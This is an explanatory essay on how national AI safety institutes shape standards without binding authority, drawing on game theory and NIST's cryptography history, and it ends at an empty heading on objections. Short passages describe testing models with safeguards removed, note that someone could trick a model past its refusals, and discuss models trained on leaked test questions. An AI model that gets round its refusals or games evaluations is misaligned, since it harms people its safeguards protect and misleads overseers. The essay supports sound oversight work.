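# Can one country's AI body set global standards, and how do national AI institutes cooperate without binding authority?

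## National AI institutes, standards and cooperation without binding rules

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Others followed, and several have since dropped "safety" from their names (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute). Ten members form an international network that has no authority over them. The American member is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and has a mandate to secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. It is not obvious how such a body could shape conduct in other countries, where it has no power to give orders.

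### Why governments founded the institutes

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister responsible called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The practical case for a government institute was that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, the companies that built them did most of the testing, and no outsider could check the results. Some tests also require information that governments keep secret. A tester has to know how a weapon works to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build it.

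*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to a British taskforce set up in April 2023. The taskforce became Britain's AI safety institute that November, when Britain also hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024. The paper groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of small technical bodies focused on safety, with no regulatory powers. The British institute had around £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The European Union's AI Office dates from the same period and does similar testing, but it also regulates, so it only partly fits the label.

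The institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The British institute's founding paper listed four subjects for these tests: help a model could give to criminals and weapon-makers, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might put a model beyond human control. The institute's other jobs were research and exchanging information. Its first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to prepare for pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it.

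Ministers also limited the institute's role. It was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues think that the lack of power helped the early institutes because it kept them nimble and out of political fights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focuses on the drawbacks. It says that under a voluntary system a company may keep a new model from the institute until it is on sale, not report an incident, or do nothing when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does.

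### An evaluation method, a standard, a norm and a law

People often run these four together. Take the question of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models' hacking ability by giving them tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert, and recording which ones they complete. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could manage tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years' experience or more. Such results depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model to show its full ability. An institute that gives the same model fewer attempts or worse tools may well report a lower score.

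A standard is a documented, agreed way of doing or measuring something. A World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty defines it as a document that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use, and "with which compliance is not mandatory" (reproduced in a handbook by the American National Standards Institute, ANSI 2022). The WTO calls the mandatory counterpart a technical regulation. For the hacking test, a standard would fix the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring, so that two laboratories could compare their results. It could do this without setting a maximum acceptable score.

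A norm is an expectation about conduct that others follow, whether or not it is written down. One example is that a developer should test a model's hacking ability before release and hold the model back if the score is alarming. Sixteen companies promised safety policies of this general kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the American evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Every policy in METR's first review, from August 2024, contained capability thresholds, which are points at which a model's abilities call for stronger precautions. The abilities covered included helping with cyberattacks. Finnemore and Sikkink argue in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that norms pass through a "life cycle" in which different motives dominate at different times, so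 companies may adopt a practice for one reason and keep it for another.

A law imposes a duty and a penalty for breaking it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but they can choose which hacking test to use.

These four roles are easy to confuse because a single test can fill all of them. An institute can devise the tasks, a standards body can write down the procedure, developers can come to expect it of one another, and a parliament can require it. Any of these steps may not happen, or they may happen in a different order.

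### What a treaty adds

In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes, the kind of arrangement that lasts as long as both sides find it useful. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they plan to share information on risks and good practice in evaluation, explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and collaborate on technical standards.

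*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes the opposite extreme, "hard" law, as precise, legally binding obligations with authority delegated to a third party. A country that changes its mind and stops complying with a binding obligation is in breach. Precise wording leaves less room to argue that no breach took place, and the third party can settle the argument. Some proposals for AI would go this far. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would develop standards and monitor compliance.

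Even a treaty has no police force to enforce it, and governments often prefer softer agreements. They may doubt that a rule they write today will suit them later, which is a serious worry when the technology changes within months. Penalties between states also tend to hurt the state that imposes them.

### Two payoff tables

The lack of a treaty matters more when a party would gain more by breaking away. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) distinguishes arrangements that hold on their own from those that need monitoring and a way to secure compliance. Small payoff tables show this difference.

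Suppose two institutes each have their own method for the hacking test. Each gains 2 if their results are comparable. An institute gains 1 more if it uses its own method, because it doesn't have to retrain staff or rewrite software. Each cell lists institute A's payoff first.

| Test methods | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's method** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's method** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

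Suppose A and B settle on A's method. B would have preferred its own, but if it now goes back to that method alone, its payoff drops from 2 to 1, so nobody has to watch or threaten it. Stein calls an arrangement self-enforcing only when a defector loses immediately from its own departure, not from how others respond.

Consultation still has value. Suppose the institutes chose without consulting, each picking its own method three times in four, the odds that give the other no reason to prefer either method. Their methods would clash in five cases out of eight, and each institute would get an average payoff of 1.5, less than the 2 that B gets by giving in.

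Suppose each of two countries can take a precaution, such as holding back a powerful model for months of testing. A country that takes it gives up 3 units of benefit but makes both countries safer, which is worth 2 units to each.

| Costly precaution | B takes it | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes it** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A skips it** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by skipping the precaution whether B takes it (2 against 1) or skips it (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both skip it and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had taken it. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and a promise alone does not change the payoffs.

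A penalty can deter a country from skipping if somebody detects the lapse. Skipping gains a country 1, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1. A fine of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of all lapses, and a fine of 10 is enough if they catch more than a tenth. Without inspection, no fine is large enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that choose whether to pause or advance their AI programmes, with payoffs ranked in the same order as those in the table. It notes that the gain from cooperation limits what each government will pay for verification. In the table, that gain is 1.

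Repeated interaction may partly substitute for a penalty. Suppose A takes the precaution until B first lapses, then stops permanently. B gets 1 in every round if it never lapses, or 2 in the round when it first lapses and 0 in every round after that. B therefore does better by never lapsing if it values the next round at more than half as much as the present one. But A still has to notice the lapse, and Stein doubted that states could rely on this mechanism, given the stakes and the risk that a state might not survive to play later rounds.

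Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting problems into one table or the other. He argued that in most negotiations the parties must first agree on a deal and then enforce it, and that a long future makes enforcement easier but agreement harder. The test-method table shows why agreement gets harder. If the method will stay in use for ten years, B can accept A's at once and collect 2 a year, for a total of 20. If B instead holds out for a year at 1 and A then gives way, B collects 3 in each of the nine remaining years, for a total of 28. Over two years both choices bring 4, so B has nothing to gain by holding out and risks A not giving way.

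The result in the precaution table also depends on the numbers chosen. If the precaution were worth less than 1.5 to each country, both would be better off without it, and if it were worth more than 3, each would take it alone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar game. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, two players earn 2 each per round if both cut corners and 1 each if both play safe. Mutual safety brings the higher expected total only when the maximum risk that builds up from unsafe play passes about 13 per cent. Governments that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether they face a dilemma.

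Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized scholars for treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Much of an institute's routine work looks more like the coordination problem in the test-method table. Institutes may argue over whose vocabulary, reporting format or scoring rule to use, but an institute that departs from the agreed version mainly makes its own results harder to compare. Comparability is an explicit aim of the network's shared guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

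The precaution table fits work in which delay or candour puts a country at a disadvantage, such as holding back a model while a foreign rival releases one, keeping a dangerous model's weights private, or telling other governments about the failures of a domestic system. Reynolds writes in CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* that states may conceal military AI systems that perform badly, to protect their reputations, or stay out of an exchange to avoid revealing what they have. In a joint testing exercise, where several institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results, agreeing on the procedure is a matter of matching, but the precaution table can apply to publishing a score that embarrasses one member's leading company.

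### Influence without legal power

A national institute can influence practice abroad by making tools good enough that others adopt them. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. The institute's Engineering Playbook also offers its whole technical set-up as a model for other evaluators' platforms. Weaker institutes have reason to accept such offers. Japan's, for example, planned from the start to draw on tests that its partners had developed.

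When an institute gets access to a model before release and the developer repairs a flaw it finds, users elsewhere benefit too, because companies sell the same model in many countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Araujo and colleagues suspect that companies grant this access partly because they fear tougher measures if they refuse. But Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, warns that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may endanger its future access.

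Governments are also customers, and the conditions in their contracts apply to any supplier that wants the work, including foreign ones. A national institute can help write those conditions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to set requirements for the firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them. This is still only a proposal, and its main aim is to help British firms.

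A country with a large market can influence products abroad through its domestic rules, because a company may find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing its AI law to matter worldwide. This kind of influence requires a legislature or regulator as well as customers. A national AI institute can contribute by supplying a test for the rules to refer to.

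A foreign parliament can also write an institute's document, or a standard that grew out of it, into its own law, making it binding on people over whom the institute has no power. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages this by requiring members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Approval by an international standards body can therefore give a test method an influence on national regulations that it lacks when only an institute has published it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes are well placed to take part in such bodies, since they already work together across borders and can bring domestic experts together. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute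 says it does not wish to mandate requirements, but hopes that best practice "could later inform formal technical standards".

Such arrangements can differ in four ways. A single government's experts, a committee of many countries, or the companies themselves may write the rule. The group that adopts it may or may not be the group that has to change its behaviour. Those who follow the rule may do so for their own convenience, to satisfy a customer or a court, or because they fear losing access. The consequences of refusing can also differ.

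## American cryptography standards and their use around the world

NIST, the agency that houses the American centre, has set encryption standards since 1977, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. It has no authority abroad. Miles Smid writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that even at home NIST could not force anyone to use its standards, and that for many years US government agencies could waive them. Smid led the project that produced the most successful of these standards, the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that now protects web traffic and wireless networks in most of the world.

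A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number, called the key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. The cipher itself can be public, but sender and receiver have to use the same one to read each other's messages. This is the same coordination problem as in the test-method table, but the consequences of a mismatch are much worse.

### The Data Encryption Standard and the Clipper chip

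NIST's first cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became the usual choice for commercial products in America and abroad. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, voted to approve it in 1986, although the United States voted against it. DES was weak because its 56-bit key allows only about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. In 1997, thousands of computers working together found a key in 96 days by trying one after another. The next year, a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours.

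The US government had already tried a different kind of cipher in 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip. The chip contained a classified cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and a system that let officials with a court order recover the key. Five outside experts examined the cipher at the government's request and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but Smid says that few people changed their minds. Manufacturers expected foreign customers to refuse a product containing an American key-recovery system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the recovery system, and by 2001 the government had all but abandoned it. Foreign buyers did not need to negotiate or protest, because they could buy other products.

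### The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard

In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted a new public cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and asked for comments on the requirements before it asked for designs. Participants at a workshop that April called for key sizes of 128 and 256 bits. Smid considers this important because critics had been suspicious of the government's choice of key size for DES from the start.

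NIST issued its formal call for ciphers on 12 September 1997. Anyone in any country could enter by submitting a full specification, source code and an analysis of known attacks. The winning cipher had to be royalty-free worldwide. NIST had no money to pay outside cryptographers, so it hoped to attract them with the prospect of fame for the designers and research topics for the others. It received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete. Ten of the complete submissions came from outside the United States, including entries from Deutsche Telekom, the Japanese telephone company NTT and a firm in Costa Rica.

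The entrants and their colleagues then tried to break one another's designs. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attack is any method that finds the key with clearly less work than trying them all. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five candidates. An attacker could break LOKI97, an Australian design, with about 2⁵⁶ messages and their encrypted versions. Breaking Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA took about 2⁶⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing. Though enormous, both numbers are far too small for a cipher meant to last decades. NIST confirmed both attacks itself and dropped all five candidates, one of them American.

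For the other candidates, the reviewers looked at safety margins. A cipher repeats its scrambling step in a number of rounds, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had 10 rounds, and the best attack broke 6, leaving a margin of 4 rounds, or 66 per cent of the number broken. Serpent, from a British, Israeli and Norwegian team, had 32 rounds with 15 broken, a margin of 113 per cent. But Serpent took more than three times as long as Rijndael to encrypt on a Pentium II processor. NIST's reviewers had no formula for weighing speed against margin. They discussed the published comments and gave reasons for keeping or rejecting each candidate.

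In March 1999 about 180 researchers from 20 countries met in Rome. In a poll at the end of the meeting, 77 wanted Rijndael among the finalists and one did not. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but the five finalists it announced that summer were the poll's top five: Rijndael, Serpent and three American designs. A year later, in New York, the organisers asked one submitter of each finalist which rival they would favour. All four of Rijndael's competitors named Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds, but NIST left the number at 10.

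Some Europeans expected IBM's entry to win, since IBM had worked with NIST on DES. On 2 October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, largely because it ran well on everything from smart cards to large computers. NIST announced the final standard's approval in December 2001, almost five years after the first notice.

The NSA entered no design. NIST had worried about what people would think if the NSA won. It had also worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in one of the candidates, which NIST would then have to reject without saying why. The two agencies discussed this harder problem but found no good answer. NIST went ahead, hoping the problem would not arise, and it did not.

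ISO included AES in its standards, as did the engineers responsible for Wi-Fi and for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Intel and other manufacturers built AES instructions into their processors. By 2021, NIST's validation programme had approved more than 5,770 AES implementations, compared with fewer than 700 DES implementations over thirty years.

Smid, who ran the AES contest, credits its openness for the standard's success, but there are other explanations. AES was free and fast, its predecessor DES was failing, and suppliers to the US government had a reason to build AES into their products. DES had also spread around the world without such a contest, so openness can't be necessary for adoption. The Clipper chip is better evidence for Smid's view. By the 1990s, universities in many countries trained people who could analyze a cipher, and the chip's secret design gave them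 and their employers a reason to reject it. The open AES contest removed that objection. After that, compatibility was the main reason to keep using AES, because a company that switched to its own cipher would cut itself off from its customers.

### Ciphers for a quantum age

A large quantum computer could break the older methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign documents. NIST has used a similar contest to replace them. It asked for comments on the requirements in August 2016, accepted 69 candidates in 2017, and had narrowed them to seven finalists and eight alternates by June 2021. This time it planned to choose several winners rather than one.

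The attacks were more dramatic than those of the 1990s. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, broke SIKE, one of the eight alternates, with an attack that ran in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for digital signatures. International teams with many European members had designed all three.

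NIST is still looking for more signature schemes. In May 2026 it advanced nine to a third round, including one called HAWK (The Hacker News, 2026). Two months later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the result affects no system in use. The same work produced a better attack on a version of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven, but it needs an impractical amount of data. An open contest gives both people and AI models time to find weaknesses like HAWK's before anyone depends on the design.

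### A random number generator with a back door

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. In the 2000s the NSA promoted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Ashur and Luykx write in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO approved it in November 2005, before NIST did. Using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, Menn reported in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (2017) that the NSA had steered the generator through four ISO meetings.

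The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *s*Q and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It then computes *s*P and takes the horizontal coordinate as the new *s*.

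Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. After seeing one output, this person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator held back, one of which gives the point *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which contains the next secret number. The next output shows which guess was right, and the attacker can then predict everything the generator will produce. Nobody else can feasibly work out *d* from P and Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has it.

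Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. NIST replied that there was no evidence that anyone had the secret number. That was true, but the mathematics made it almost impossible for an outsider to get such evidence. The standard stayed in place for another six years. Then Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Reuters reported that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to put the generator into a toolkit for programmers. NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and ISO and other bodies withdrew their approval.

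Public review worked in the narrow sense that outside experts found the problem within two years of ISO's decision. But no deadline or rival candidate forced a decision here, whereas in the AES contest NIST had bound itself to respond to such findings. An ISO committee with members from many countries had also approved the generator, so international approval did not guarantee that it was secure.

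### Simon and Speck

In 2013, the year of the leaks, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two new ciphers for small, cheap devices with little computing power. The agency wanted companies that sold to the US government to use them, and thought companies would be more likely to do so if ISO made the ciphers a global standard. The American delegation proposed them in 2014.

According to Menn, delegates from several countries objected that the designers had published no peer-reviewed account, that industry had neither adopted the ciphers nor shown a clear need for them, and that academics had made some progress in attacking them. Many also distrusted the source. "I don't trust the designers," said the Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman. A German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, asked how ISO could expect people to use algorithms from an agency that had recently compromised its standards.

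ISO twice voted to delay the NSA's ciphers. In October 2016 a majority of individual delegates backed them, but in the country vote that followed, the ciphers fell one vote short of the required two-thirds. In March 2017 the Americans handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and dropped the weakest versions. The rest then advanced by a single vote, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed. But the explanation had come three years late, and in April 2018 ISO rejected the ciphers. *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) attributes the rejection to the NSA's constant refusal to explain its design decisions and to the many questions that remained open even after it released a rationale.

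None of the opponents had found a back door. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, said that nobody had broken them but conceded that trust in US government participants had gone. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018), Bruce Schneier, who had co-designed one of the American finalists for AES, also doubted that the ciphers contained a back door. So ISO may well have turned down two sound ciphers. Its members lost little, because ISO had already standardised two other ciphers for small devices (ESMT, *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*). Even Curtis Dukes, a former head of the NSA's defensive division, questioned whether anyone needed the new ones.

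The refusal was also only partial. In November 2018 ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in the kind of radio-frequency tags that track goods, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A proposal that one committee rejects may still be accepted by another with a more specific need.

### The unexplained seeds

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Dual_EC_DRBG used three of them. Its back door depended on the choice of the points P and Q, not on the curves, but the curves raised a similar suspicion. Koblitz and Menezes recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015) that in the 1990s supporters of a rival method accused the NSA of planting a back door in an earlier signature standard.

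Each curve has an equation with a constant, *b*, which the standard derives by putting a 20-byte "seed" through a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length that nobody can feasibly work backwards from, so the NSA couldn't have picked a convenient *b* and then found a seed to match. But it could have tried seed after seed until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The agency supplied the seeds and did not say where they came from. The usual story was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, who died in 2023, had produced them by hashing a joke sentence about deserving a pay rise and then forgotten the wording.

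That year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a reward of $12,288 for the answer, tripled if it went to charity. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced an answer on 16 October 2026. The NSA had used a standard random number generator that came with many computers and started it from the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure as a program and reproduced the published seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd that the generator produces from the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

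The finding greatly limits how many seeds the NSA could have searched. Two cryptographers had described a way to hide a weakness by choosing among 2⁷⁰ seeds, or about 10²¹. Someone with that many tries could hope to find a weakness that occurs in one curve in 10²¹. Valsorda generously allowed the agency 16 usable curves for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, which gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. With so few, the agency could hope to find a weakness only if it were a trillion times more common. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others.

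The curves were probably sound all along, but the silence about them still did damage. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust". Valsorda says the speculation harmed confidence in good systems, and now prefers the NIST curves to their best-known rival, although new post-quantum signatures are about to replace both. Critics had long suggested a simple alternative, taking the seed from the digits of a number such as pi, and a European group did this for its own curves in 2005. A sentence in the original standard about the clock and the generator would have worked nearly as well.

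Despite the damage, users did not reject the curves en masse. They came to be used for signing the certificates that Valsorda says secure much of the web, and Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted them. A similar lack of explanation hurt the ciphers Simon and Speck far more. The curves were in wide use before the leaks of 2013, so abandoning them would have been expensive, whereas the ciphers were new, had approved competitors and arrived just as trust collapsed. A standards body can apparently leave its choices unexplained as long as its users have no good alternative and no recent scandal in mind.

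### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

An AI institute that wanted other countries to follow its standards could imitate the AES contest. It could invite test methods from any country, let rival teams look for faults in them, publish its reasons and choose a foreign method if it was the best. But the contest relied on features of cryptography that AI testing lacks.

A cipher is a fixed piece of public mathematics, so a researcher in Leuven or Haifa can study it with the same information as NIST, and others can check any attack by repeating it. A test of an AI model is harder to repeat. The score depends on how the testers draw out the model's abilities, outsiders need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the company may have replaced the model by the time they get it.

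Five years was a reasonable time to spend choosing a cipher that has lasted twenty-five. By contrast, the British institute's hacking tests went from tasks for beginners to tasks for experts in about two years. If a committee took five years to agree on tasks, they would no longer distinguish between models by the time it finished. The committee might do better to standardise things that change slowly, such as how testers report the number of attempts and the tools they allowed each model.

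Publishing a cipher improves it because more people look for flaws, but when an institute publishes its AI test questions, developers can train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little. Some questions also contain secrets about weapons, and the NSA itself has a role in classified AI tests. Verdicts that officials can't explain, which NIST feared in the 1990s, could therefore become routine.

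The story of the seeds suggests a partial remedy. An institute can keep its questions secret and still publish how it wrote and selected them. It can also publish a hash of the whole set on the day of the test. When it later releases the retired questions, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them. Publishing the hash would take almost no effort and would rule out some kinds of tampering, though it wouldn't prove that the questions were good.

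Compatibility also matters less for AI testing than for encryption. Two computers need a common cipher to communicate, but an institute can use its own test results even if another institute tests differently. If comparability were worth less than 1 to B in the test-method table, B would keep its own method no matter how openly A had developed the other one.

People who adopt a cipher want it to be strong because it protects their own data. A company that adopts an AI test, by contrast, may prefer an easy one, and a government may prefer one on which its own companies do well. An open process can reassure them that the test's author has no hidden purpose, but it gives them no reason to want a test that their products might fail.

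## The American centre and its mandate to secure US dominance of AI standards

The new cipher that NIST chose in 2000 was designed by two Belgians, which probably made it easier for other countries to trust the choice. NIST's AI centre, which has had three names in three years, has a more competitive mandate. Since its first renaming, its duties have included securing American dominance of international AI standards.

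### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test new models.

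Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategy in May 2024, together with a plan for the international network. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* bases the strategy on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Raimondo wanted the rules "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", but did not speak of dominance. By that autumn the department had also built a consortium of about 280 members to work on AI safety.

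Her successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". A week earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had described a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model, and promised "we're not going to regulate it".

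The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, but little else changed. Its present mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre had changed more in 2025. The original range of risks in the table comes from ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

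| | Original mission (2023–24) | Present mission (since June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main role** | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| **Risks** | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, plus back doors in adversaries' systems |
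| **Standards** | Help develop standards for safety, security and testing | Help industry develop voluntary standards and "ensure U.S. dominance" of international ones |
| **Other countries** | "Align and coordinate" work with allied institutes | "Guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" |

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie nevertheless saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is fair for testing, since the centre still evaluates models for dangerous abilities and relies on companies to volunteer. But its mandate no longer includes individual rights or the authentication of content, and the two clauses about foreign governments have no counterpart in the Institute's original mandate.

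Nobody has defined "dominance". It could mean that American experts lead the international committees, that the committees adopt American drafts, or that American products are so common that the way they work becomes the standard whatever the committees decide. Whether AES counts as American dominance depends on the definition, because the world accepted the American process that selected it, but the design was foreign.

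### The agreements with developers

The centre can't demand to see companies' models, so it signs agreements with the companies instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden years. Experts from the British and American bodies look for weaknesses in the two companies' systems and help fix them, as UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains.

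In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adding to the companies it already worked with. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, a developer may hand over a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. This matters for elicitation because if a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. Someone who stole the model or tricked it into cooperating could get past the refusal and use any such ability.

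Within a week the announcement was gone from the government's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link first produced an error message and later led to the centre's home page. The deletion removed the official description of what the companies had agreed to, which a foreign government would want to read before relying on the results. The centre kept its role, and in October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still described it as part of the administration's system for testing models before deployment.

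NIST also lists a research agreement between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under the memorandum, the centre supports evaluation when the government procures AI. Of all these arrangements, this one comes closest to giving the centre leverage, because suppliers that want federal customers may have to care about the evaluation.

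### The case for dominance

In July 2025, the week the administration published its AI Action Plan, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that America has the best cloud companies, chips, models and applications. Together these make up a "stack", and he wanted to "make the entire world run on our American AI stack". NIST would go "back to basics" and concentrate on measurement, so that everyone would be "talking the same language around how you do an eval" (GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief* reports the speech), and industry would then write the standards.

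Kratsios did not explain how exports become standards, but the steps are easy to infer. A ministry in another country buys American chips, cloud services and models. Its engineers learn the American tools for recording, restricting and testing what a model does. Its auditors base their checklists on the reports these tools produce. When the country legislates, its officials start from the formats they already know.

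The test-method table shows why this might work. If B's staff have trained on A's tools from the start, B can avoid switching by using A's method. B then gets 3 by matching A and 0 by using its own method, so it has no reason to insist on its own.

By this argument, moving early is an advantage, and China is trying to do so too. *Allies and partners* (2026), an Atlantic Council brief by Scott and Pan, describes how Beijing offers developing countries open-source technology, in contrast to proprietary American AI, and joins like-minded governments in submissions to the United Nations. According to the brief, adversaries will "fill the vacuum" if America does not lead on AI safety and security. Defenders of the dominance strategy can therefore argue that other countries must choose between American and Chinese technical conventions, with no neutral option, and that the American ones at least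 come from a democracy.

The same reasoning explains the clause on foreign regulation. If a European or Asian rule makes American models slower or more expensive to sell, it also slows the spread of everything that comes with them.

The government is backing the idea with the American AI Export Program, which Kratsios presented at a summit in India in 2026. Scott and Pan list its main parts: a scheme to fit partner countries' leading AI companies into the American stack; finance through the World Bank, the Export-Import Bank and an American development lender; and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help governments use AI in public services.

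The argument has a gap even if its claims about exports are true, because a country can buy an American model and test it with a method developed elsewhere. Inspect, the evaluation software that several national institutes share, is British. Exports may spread American conventions for building and running AI systems much more readily than those for evaluating them.

### Objections to the strategy

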